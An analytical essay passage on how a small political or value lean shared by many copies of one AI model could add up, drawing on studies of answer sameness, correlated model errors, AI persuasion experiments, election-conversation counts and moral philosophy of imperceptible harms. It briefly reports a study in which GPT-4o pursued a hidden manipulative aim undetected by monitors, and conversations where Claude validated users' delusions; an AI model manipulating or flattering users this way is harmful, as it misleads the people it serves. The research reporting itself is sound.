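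The experiment was deliberately simple, with two words, one model per group and a reward for matching. Most conversations with an assistant differ from this because the copies never interact. But for agents that trade or negotiate with one another, multiplying one copy's lean by the number of copies could give the wrong direction for the group's overall lean.

### Sameness in open-ended answers

Numbers and word pairs are artificial tests, and users more often ask for things like a slogan, a story or some ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Answers to unrelated requests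 typically score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. Some phrases reappeared word for word even after a request was reworded.

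Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format, so they score highly even if their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. There was also no comparison with people, who may be just as repetitive.

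When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have used that comparison since antiquity, so the models may have learned it from them. Across twelve topics, asking for something more original cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

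### Similarity between different models

If different models made independent mistakes, users could protect themselves by consulting several, and competition between companies would limit the effect of any one model's bias. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes are independent, using answers from more than 350 models. For questions that two models both got wrong, they measured how often the models gave the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

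Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, which was the same at every firm, but applying to more firms would have done little to help the group.

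Other tests also find considerable similarity:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that correlation, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.
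- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that choosing two models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation of their errors only from 0.36 to 0.26.

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard for all of them. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, an independent research briefing, Zinner (2026) tried to separate this from other causes of agreement. Before adjustment, the median agreement between models was 0.498, on a scale where zero means no more than chance. After Zinner adjusted for estimates of how hard each question was and how well it separated strong models from weak ones, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, close to zero. In a new test of ten systems on 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between model families.

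This weakens the case that models share hidden defects, but it does not overturn Kim and colleagues' result. They counted cases where two models gave the same wrong answer. A question's difficulty can explain why both models got it wrong, but not by itself why their answers matched. A tempting wrong option might explain the match, and the Colombian study suggests that such options are often responsible.

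Assistants can also fail together because they receive the same bad input, such as a false web page that several of them find. Zinner found that severely conflicting instructions made joint failures about four times as common. The evidence on shared false information was much weaker, and in the newest set of models it was consistent with no effect.

### Whether users' circumstances change the lean

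Copies might still make different choices if they adapted to the people they talk to. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagree about them. Pourdavood rewrote each question as a request for advice, such as one from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. Some versions began by saying which of twelve countries the user was writing from. Claude then rated the position each piece of advice implied, and a human check of 40 ratings found close agreement.

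Naming the country barely changed the advice. The average effect was 0.108 standard deviations, about half the size researchers conventionally call small. The rated position did not change in three quarters of the comparisons. When it did, it moved towards the country's actual views 60% of the time.

Claude's positions changed little across repeated runs or when the system prompt was removed. When Pourdavood asked Claude each survey question directly five times, Claude gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions with enough usable replies. Without the system prompt, Claude refused to answer far more often, but the answers it gave were almost the same (correlation 0.98). But a single sentence naming a country is a weak cue, and users who describe their families or beliefs at length might get more varied advice.

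Language seems to matter more, at least for tone. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) examined 309,815 conversations, split equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labeled the values expressed in each conversation, and the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and put the most weight on accuracy and precision in English and Russian. This is compatible with Pourdavood's results, because an answer can be warmer without recommending anything different.

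Anthropic describes the differences between its models as small compared with the variation between conversations. The largest was in Opus 4.7, which leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations from the average of all the conversations. A lean of that size is hard to see in one conversation, but in an average over a million independent conversations it would be 240 times the standard error.

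Differences between the answers that copies give in different languages may also cancel out less than they seem to. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. If the Hindi feedback is more encouraging, and a bank in Delhi receives loan applications only from people who asked in Hindi, the stricter feedback in Russian doesn't offset the encouragement those applicants received.

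## What has been measured of one AI's influence on many people

Similar answers have a combined effect only if they change what people think or do. Researchers have good measurements of this for AI that they instructed to persuade. A conversation of a few minutes with such an AI can move opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. There is much less evidence about ordinary use, which is far more common. AI companies can count how often users ask about politics, but they can't tell from those counts how many people changed their minds. Hardly any experiment could detect a shift as small as the one in the ballot example.

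### AI told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model which side to argue, across 707 issues. After conversations averaging nine minutes, participants' opinions were 9.4 points closer to the model's side than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 15.2 points.

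These points measure how strongly people agree, not how they vote. A person can move ten points, from 20 to 30, and still disagree, while a move of four points, from 48 to 52, is enough to change sides.

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 7 points, and talking with the same model added another 3 or 4. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

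Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. These can work on many people without adjustment, so a lean shared by all the copies could move opinions even if the copies knew nothing about their users. Developers can also make a model more persuasive for everyone at once. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier version of about the same size, which Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to further training by OpenAI. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower.

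Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion during campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). Participants had a dialogue of three to five rounds with a model randomly assigned to argue for one side. The dialogues moved voters considerably more than political advertising typically does, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the models were particularly good at softening the views of opposing voters, such as Trump supporters' views of Kamala Harris.

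Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes in its summary of the research. This could have made the effect smaller by putting them on guard, or larger by making them pay closer attention than they would at home. Someone who asks an assistant for neutral help with a ballot has less reason to be on guard.

### AI used in the ordinary way

Models use persuasive techniques even when nobody asks them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) took 40 questions from Reddit, about subjects such as politics and mental health, and had AI play both the user and the assistant. They generated 6,000 conversations by combining the questions with 15 styles of user reply, five models and two sets of instructions. One set told the assistant to be persuasive, and the other gave little guidance on how to answer. Under the second set, 7,654 of 7,657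 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

The list of techniques was broad, however, and even included encouragement. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of the AI replies. Almost any answer that gives reasons would qualify, and a long answer has more chances to include a technique than a short comment. Because AI also played the users, the audit could not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

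The number of techniques an AI uses may also be a poor measure of how much it changes people's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

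Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested ordinary use more directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and to fill in a standard values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma, most participants could talk for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to support people's reasoning without recommending an action or promoting any value. The other participants read a fixed text that drew on considerations from the same three models.

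People who talked with a model gave more weight to their own interests, relative to their obligations to others, than people who only read the text. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, which is small to medium by convention. The difference had shrunk almost to zero by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, so dividing users among them would not have canceled the shift. How much the shift mattered is less clear, because the participants' advice did not become detectably more alike. Both groups received AI-generated considerations, so the comparison did not measure any influence from the considerations themselves.

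The fading is reassuring about people's long-term values, but less so about decisions they make during or just after a conversation. Someone who asks about a job offer and accepts it ten minutes later decides while the shift is strongest. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small lasting effect.

Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues that compared the two kinds of use directly. Five-minute chats with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgments had an effect that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats produced no change. The neutral chats were about an unrelated topic, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person asks for balanced help with a moral question.

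### AI-associated words in speech

If AI influences many people slightly, traces might appear in how they talk. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked for such traces in 1,326 podcast episodes. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and half the episodes date from before that year and half from after it. They chose unscripted conversations because written text may contain words that a person copied from a model.

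The 22 million words of transcript included 20 words that researchers associate with AI, such as "delve" and "surpass". On a weighted average, these became about 23% more common. A comparison group of 87 synonyms rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance. Among the 20 words, "surpass" more than doubled, but "crucial" fell by a quarter. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 30 uses to about 50, and chance could explain the increase.

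The design can show that speech changed but not why, and Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Everyone on the podcasts lived through the same years, so the study has no comparison group without exposure to AI. The words may have been spreading already, and the podcasts' guests and topics may have changed. Lex Fridman's show supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so changes in that show alone could affect the average.

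A stronger test would compare speakers who use AI heavily with similar speakers who rarely use it, or track words that one company's models overuse and another's don't. If AI turned out to be the cause, it would show that a tendency shared by an AI's copies can affect how people talk even when they aren't using it. Opinions might still be harder to change than vocabulary, because people have little reason to resist a new word.

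### From a rate to a count

Even a rare type of conversation can occur many times a day on a widely used chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe type had the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this type each day.

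The researchers found signs that a distorted belief had actually taken hold, such as a user acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations, or 48,000 a day at the same scale. They think this is probably an underestimate, since people who act on bad advice seldom return to the conversation to report it.

Classification errors could push the figures the other way. More than 95% of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. But when the true rate is this low, even rare false alarms can inflate the measured rate. If the AI wrongly labeled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

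The AI's influence in the 76,000 conversations also doesn't all run in one direction. The most common way of distorting reality was to validate what the user already believed. One user may become more certain that colleagues are spying on them, and another that they are a prophet. This agreement may harm many people without favoring any one side. But where most users already share a mistaken belief, agreement would push them the same way.

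Elections show the same gap between counts and effects. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 US conversations with Claude. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues, 0.51% (about 1,275) were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the conversations came from September 21–27, and the 0.01% was the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The sample therefore probably contained fewer than 25 requests for voting advice.

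Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis, gives a similar figure. Politics was the main subject of about half a percent of conversations in its data from April and May, and 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. That works out to about 0.015% of all conversations.

Suppose an assistant had 100 million US conversations a day and the rates in Anthropic's sample applied to it. In the six weeks before an election, it would receive about 420,000 requests for voting advice and have 21 million conversations about elections. The numbers could be higher, because political use rises as an election approaches. On Election Day 2026, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, ten times the September rate, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

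None of these numbers measures changed votes. Some voters have more than one of the conversations, and some conversations are only requests for the address of a polling station. Saturation, replacement and opposing leans would reduce the total further.

There are about 50 times as many election conversations overall as there are requests for advice, the category that looks most worrying. A lean one-fiftieth as strong as the one in requests for advice would have the same total effect if it were spread across all election conversations.

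A share of conversations can also be a poor guide to the number of people involved. If only one of a voter's 200 conversations with an AI is about the election, that is 0.5% of the conversations, but the AI could still influence that voter. This helps explain why elections account for 0.51% of conversations with Claude while 8% of American adults told Pew that they were using chatbots for election information. Pew also asked about all chatbots, while Anthropic counted only conversations with Claude.

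### How large a study would have to be

To measure changed votes, researchers could randomly assign some voters to an assistant with a lean and others to one without it, then compare how they vote. In the ballot example, the two groups would differ by 0.1 percentage points. By convention, researchers plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. With opinion evenly divided, the number of people needed is

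People in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/0.001² ≈ 3.9 million.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. One vote has a variance of 0.25, and the factor of 2 accounts for random variation in both groups. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a lean a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

| People in each group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | Votes this difference would move among ten million people |
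|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 630,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 points | 63,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 20,000 |
| 3,900,000 | 0.1 points | 10,000 |

If Hackenburg and colleagues had divided all their participants into two equal groups and recorded votes, they could have reliably detected a difference of about 1 percentage point, ten times the lean in the ballot example. A study that finds no effect can therefore rule out a large lean in each conversation, but not a small one that moves tens of thousands of votes.

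A small study can also mislead when its result is statistically significant. Suppose researchers test the 0.1-point lean with 10,000 people in each group. They have about a 5% chance of a significant result, hardly more than if there were no lean. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 1.4 points, which is 14 times the true difference. About a third of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

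Studies could detect small effects more easily by using opinion ratings from before and after a conversation, which contain more information than a single yes or no. If the remaining random variation had a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, a study could detect an average shift of 0.1 point with about 350,000 people in each group. But researchers would then have to estimate how many votes such a small shift represents.

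A company with a billion users could find enough people to test whether a slanted AI assistant changes how they vote, and Facebook once ran a very large experiment on voter turnout. But ballots are secret, so the company would have to rely on what millions of people said about how they voted. It would also have to give some of them a deliberately slanted assistant during an election. Outside researchers usually can't choose which version of a model people use.

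Looking for the lean in the model's answers is much easier because it needs no voters, but measuring how many votes the lean moves requires experiments on people.

### From the experiment to an election

To apply the experimental results to a whole country, we need to know how many people would have such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants, name attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside experiments. Participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they averaged seven, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. However, they had already signed up for a study, and most people don't spend their free time debating policy with a chatbot.

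Fading reduces the effect further. If we generously treat a point on the opinion scale as a percentage point in the chance of voting yes, and 39% of the 9.4-point effect remains after a month, each conversation still moves a voter by about 3.7 points. For the average shift across all voters to reach 0.1 point, about one voter in 37 would need to have one of these conversations. If the conversations took place the day before the vote and their effect had not faded, one in 94 would be enough. The rise in election questions on Election Day suggests that some people ask at the last moment.

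Warnings can weaken persuasion too, though perhaps not by much. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans and try to correct an economic misconception each of them held. The correction was 28% smaller among participants who first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party than among those who read a neutral message. If a warning had the same effect on the persuasive conversations above, the share of voters needed after the effect had faded for a month would rise from one in 37 to one in 27. Arguments from an opposing campaign might weaken persuasion more, because they give voters a reason to change their minds back rather than only a reason to distrust the source.

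Outside experiments, people also choose when to ask and what to ask for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. She asked Claude for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman. She had set the goal herself, but the advice may still have decided whether she voted for Bass or Raman.

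Self-selection can therefore reduce AI's influence on which side people support while increasing it on choices they have not yet made. According to Anthropic, Claude users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Since these contests get little news coverage, an answer may influence voters more than it would a random participant in an experiment. A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis similarly said that people tend to ask about things they are not yet sure of.

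The largest gap in the evidence is still the difference between AI told to persuade and AI in ordinary use. If the 8% of adults who use chatbots for election information also make up 8% of voters, an average shift of 0.1 point across the electorate would require a lean of 1.25 points among those users. That is about an eighth of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for AI told to persuade. It is also much easier to detect than a 0.1-point lean spread evenly over everyone. An experiment on those users would need about 50,000 people, split into two equal groups, which is fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

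## Whether a contribution too small to notice counts morally

In the ballot example, the effect of a single answer is too small for the voter to notice or for most experiments to detect. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether an act with so small an effect can be wrong, even when many people act the same way. Most of their examples involve many separate people who each do a little. Copies of an AI model differ from those people because a single decision by the developer can determine what all the copies do.

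### The argument for ignoring small contributions

The argument has three premises:

1. An act is wrong because of its effects only if it makes someone worse off.
2. Nobody is worse off unless they could notice the difference.
3. Nobody could notice the difference that this act makes.

If all three are true, the act's effects don't make it wrong, though something else might. For example, a copy that lies to a voter may wrong that voter even if the lie changes nothing. But the assistant in the ballot example tells no lies, so the case against any single answer rests mainly on its effects.

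The British philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked this argument in 1975 with a story about bandits, summarized in *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes. One hundred villagers each have a bowl of 100 baked beans for lunch. If 100 bandits each ate one villager's lunch, each bandit would plainly do harm. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would miss a single bean, so the argument implies that no bandit does wrong. But together the bandits take all 10,000 beans, so each bandit still gets a full lunch and the villagers still go hungry.

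Glover's answer was the *principle of divisibility*. When many acts together cause a harm that people can notice, each act counts as a fraction of that harm, even if its own effect is too small to notice. Each bandit therefore does one hundredth of the harm, or one lunch's worth. Glover meant the principle for harms that build up gradually, such as pollution, not for elections, where a sharp boundary separates winning from losing.

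Glover also described a "size illusion". Someone who realizes that their donation won't end a famine may come to think that it won't matter to anybody, even if it would save a life. Similarly, 10,000 votes are only 0.1% of ten million, but they can still decide a close election.

### Parfit's five mistakes

The best-known attack on the argument comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, which describes five mistakes in "moral mathematics".

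Parfit measures a person's contribution by comparing what happens if they act with what happens if they don't. It is a mistake to divide the group's total effect equally among its members instead. Suppose floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and four people standing on a platform would supply enough weight to raise them in a lift. Five people are available, and the fifth could instead save ten people elsewhere. If all five stand on the platform, equal division credits each of them with 20 lives, more than the ten the fifth could have saved elsewhere. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth saves no one by joining them and lets ten people die. Equal division would also exaggerate an assistant's effect if most of its users would otherwise have asked a rival with the same lean.

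Another mistake is to consider only the effects of each act on its own. Suppose X and Y shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does, so neither would be acting wrongly if only individual effects counted. Parfit finds this absurd and holds that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

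Parfit decides whose acts belong to the set by finding the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire isn't in the group, because it would have been enough for X and Y to act differently.

People also go wrong by ignoring very small chances. Parfit uses an estimate that one vote in a large, closely divided state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Since there were then about 200 million Americans, an altruist should vote if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. Small chances also matter when they are repeated often. If an assistant receives six billion messages a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of making a certain error on each, it would make that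 error about 6,000 times daily.

The last two mistakes are to ignore very small effects and to ignore imperceptible ones. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, 1,000 torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine 1,000 times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but ends the day in severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer now makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and argues that they act just as wrongly as they used to.

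Each torturer may be acting wrongly because he adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of 1,000 victims, which adds up to a great deal, or because he belongs to a group that inflicts severe pain. Parfit separates these explanations with the case of the Single Torturer. One morning, only one torturer comes to work, and natural causes have already left the victims in as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would produce. When he presses the button once, he affects each victim just as the 501st turn would on an ordinary day, but he is not acting as part of a group.

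Parfit is inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but knows that many people disagree. He therefore argues that it is safer to object to the Harmless Torturers because of what they do together. That objection works whether or not imperceptible pain exists.

### When a small chance is as bad as an average share

Parfit's appeal to groups requires accepting that an act can be wrong even if nothing would have gone better without it. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to defend consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences, without that idea. Kagan argues that each act can be judged by its *expected value* alone, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.

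Suppose n people act, and one of the acts triggers the whole of a harm B, which is a negative number. The acts also bring benefits worth g in total, which the n people share equally. Someone who doesn't know which act will be the trigger has a 1/n chance of causing B, so

Expected value of one act = (1/n)(B + g/n) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (B + g)/n.

If the total harm exceeds the total benefit, the result is negative for every person. A small chance of causing the whole harm is as bad as certainly causing an average share of it.

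Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. If they buy exactly 75 in a day, the butcher orders three crates. Had any one of those 75 customers stayed away, the butcher would have ordered only two, so all of them made a difference. If customers buy 67, the butcher orders two crates and would have done so without any one of them. A customer who has no idea how many others will buy has a one in 25 chance of being part of a total that is a multiple of 25, in which case the purchase makes a difference of 25 chickens. The expected effect is therefore one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one after every sale.

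The calculation depends on the customer not knowing how many others will buy a chicken. Kagan accepts that someone who knows exactly 66 others will buy one can buy the 67th without affecting how many chickens suffer. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually have at least some such knowledge. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and gets rid of the rest cheaply. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if this month's sales exceed 18,000.

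Kagan's reply works for the butcher but fails badly here. Each purchase would lead to one extra shirt on average if it had a one in 5,000 chance of triggering the 5,000 extra shirts, but a buyer who knows Richard's sales record knows that the chance is far smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that sales to other people follow a normal distribution with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95% of months fall in Richard's usual range. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about one in 82 billion. Multiplying by 5,000 gives an average of one extra shirt for every 16 million purchases.

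Budolfson thinks real supply chains are often like Richard's business. Wholesalers and shops reliably have some slack at every stage, and even a little can be enough if people can count on it. Electricity is similar, because a power station can't detect one household turning off its lights.

However, the result depends heavily on how sure the buyer is. Suppose Richard can print enough shirts to meet demand during the month, and there is a 1% chance that they become fashionable and sales land anywhere between 16,000 and 26,000 with equal probability. That alone gives a one in a million chance of exactly 18,000 other sales, and an average of one extra shirt for every 200 purchases. This is still far below the average share, but it is about 80,000 times the earlier estimate.

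A buffer also protects less if its size follows demand. If Richard always printed a third more shirts than he had sold the month before, he would still waste thousands, but each additional sale would lead him to print 1.33 more shirts. So waste in a system doesn't prove that one more purchase is harmless. Elections can resemble either Richard's business or the butcher's, since the chance that one vote decides the result depends heavily on how predictable the other votes are.

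### Helping without making a difference

If Budolfson is right, many people sometimes cause a harm together even though none of them has a realistic chance of changing the outcome. Nefsky (2023) calls this *the problem of collective impact* in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. It arises when people could avoid or reduce a serious harm if enough of them chose a certain way, but one person's choice doesn't seem to make a difference.

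Nefsky's solution is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Hillary Clinton supporter who thinks of voting as real progress towards a Clinton victory, although she doesn't believe her vote will change the result. Nefsky thinks the supporter is getting something right. On this account, an act can help as long as the outcome might still not happen and too few people acting that way might be part of the reason.

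Parfit's case of the Drops of Water illustrates the condition. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint adds only a thousandth of a pint to what each man drinks. Adding a pint can help while the cart might still leave partly empty, but once the cart is full, another pint runs down a drain.

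It is harder to explain why this kind of help matters. If a pint leaves every man exactly as thirsty as he would have been without it, what is the point of pouring it in? *What is the point of helping?* argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases. It also argues that Nefsky has not identified a reason for people to act when they can't make a difference, even if they sometimes have one.

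It also matters how strong the reason to contribute is. Nye (2024) argues that it should be proportional to the expected benefit, even on theories that consider more than expected value. Someone who knows only that an act helps can't work out how much effort or expense it justifies. This is a serious problem for a copy that has to weigh a slight influence on an election against the value of giving a voter a useful answer.

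### Effects that nobody can notice

In Kagan's butcher example, most purchases change nothing and a few change a lot. In the torturers' case, by contrast, each turn of the switch increases the current slightly, but no turn seems to increase the pain. If so, no turn has even a small chance of causing a large harm, and its expected harm is zero.

Kagan replies that such cases are impossible. Asked whether it hurts, the victim will answer "no" at setting 0 and "yes" at setting 1,000. If each setting felt the same as the one before, the victim would give the same answer at every setting, so at least one step must feel different. The victim might overlook the difference when comparing two neighboring settings, but notice it when comparing each of them with setting 0. Every turn of the switch therefore has some chance of making a difference that matters, as in the chicken case.

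Barnett's *No Free Lunch* summarizes two objections Nefsky has raised to Kagan's argument. If the argument is about the pain itself, it resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing them all does. Philosophers disagree about how to solve that puzzle, so Kagan can't assume that there must be a sharp boundary. If the argument is about the victim's answers, those answers may not match the pain perfectly.

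Barnett offers an argument that avoids both objections. Imagine 10,000 thirsty travelers on a staircase with 10,000 steps, one traveler to a step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to the top one, which holds 10,000 drops, or a pint. Suppose that one drop never makes any difference to a person's suffering. Now the traveler on the bottom step moves to the top, and everyone else moves down a step. The 9,999 who move down each lose one drop and suffer no more than before, while the one who moves up gains almost a pint and suffers much less. Total suffering would have to fall. But there is still one traveler on every step, so if the travelers are all alike, the total can't have changed. At least some single drops must therefore make a difference to suffering.

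This is a stronger reply than Kagan's because it doesn't depend on anyone describing their pain accurately. It also means that an effect can matter even if the person affected can't notice it.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) raises a different problem, in which one person takes all the small steps. The self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, receives $10,000 for each step up, and can never turn it back down. White (2017) explains that the self-torturer can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers the next one and the extra money. After 1,000 steps that each looked like an improvement, he has $10 million but is worse off than when he started, in so much pain that he would give it all back to turn the device off.

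Quinn thought that most people are in a similar position. One of his examples, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), is eating, where one more bite never affects a person's appearance but very many bites do. His solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. According to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, he held that a person is still bound by such a plan if it correctly anticipated everything that happened later, including the wish to take one more step.

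An AI developer could get into the same trouble by releasing a series of updates. Suppose each update makes the model lean another 0.1 percentage points towards yes, and the developer compares each version only with the one before, using 10,000 people in each group. A test of that size reliably detects only differences of about 2 points or more, so it would miss nearly all of these shifts. After 20 updates, the lean would be 2 points, or 200,000 votes among ten million people. The developer would have a good chance of detecting that total by comparing the newest version with the original, just as Kagan's victim may notice a change only by going back to setting 0. To follow Quinn's advice, the developer would also have to decide beforehand how much total drift to accept.

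### When one decision produces all the acts

People often excuse a small contribution by saying that others will act anyway. Someone might take a job at a chemical weapons laboratory, reasoning that another applicant would otherwise take it. Glover accepted that if an act truly makes no difference, its consequences can't make it wrong. But the excuse assumes that the others' choices are already fixed.

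Suppose that the 67 customers at Kagan's butcher are shopping agents, all copies of one model. If the other 66 purchases will happen regardless, the 67th makes no difference to how many chickens the butcher orders. But suppose that the developer's standing instructions determine all 67 purchases. If the agents all buy, the butcher orders two crates, or 50 chickens, and if none of them buy, he orders no crates. The developer's decision therefore affects 50 chickens, although no single purchase affects any.

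A buffer also protects a large decision less than a small one. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) recommends asking how many people would have to change their behavior together to get through a buffer. In a normal month, one more customer can safely ignore the threshold in Richard's T-shirt business. But if an assistant sends Richard 4,000 extra customers, his expected sales rise to 19,000, and with the same standard deviation as before, he has a 98% chance of exceeding 18,000.

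A developer who knowingly leaves a political lean in a model is therefore in a poor position to argue that each contribution is too small to matter. In the Bad Old Days, a torturer could have pointed out that none of his 1,000 turns of the switch made a noticeable difference. Nobody would accept that as a defense, because he chose to make all of them. The developer likewise can't excuse a decision that moves an expected 10,000 votes by pointing out that its effect is spread across ten million conversations.

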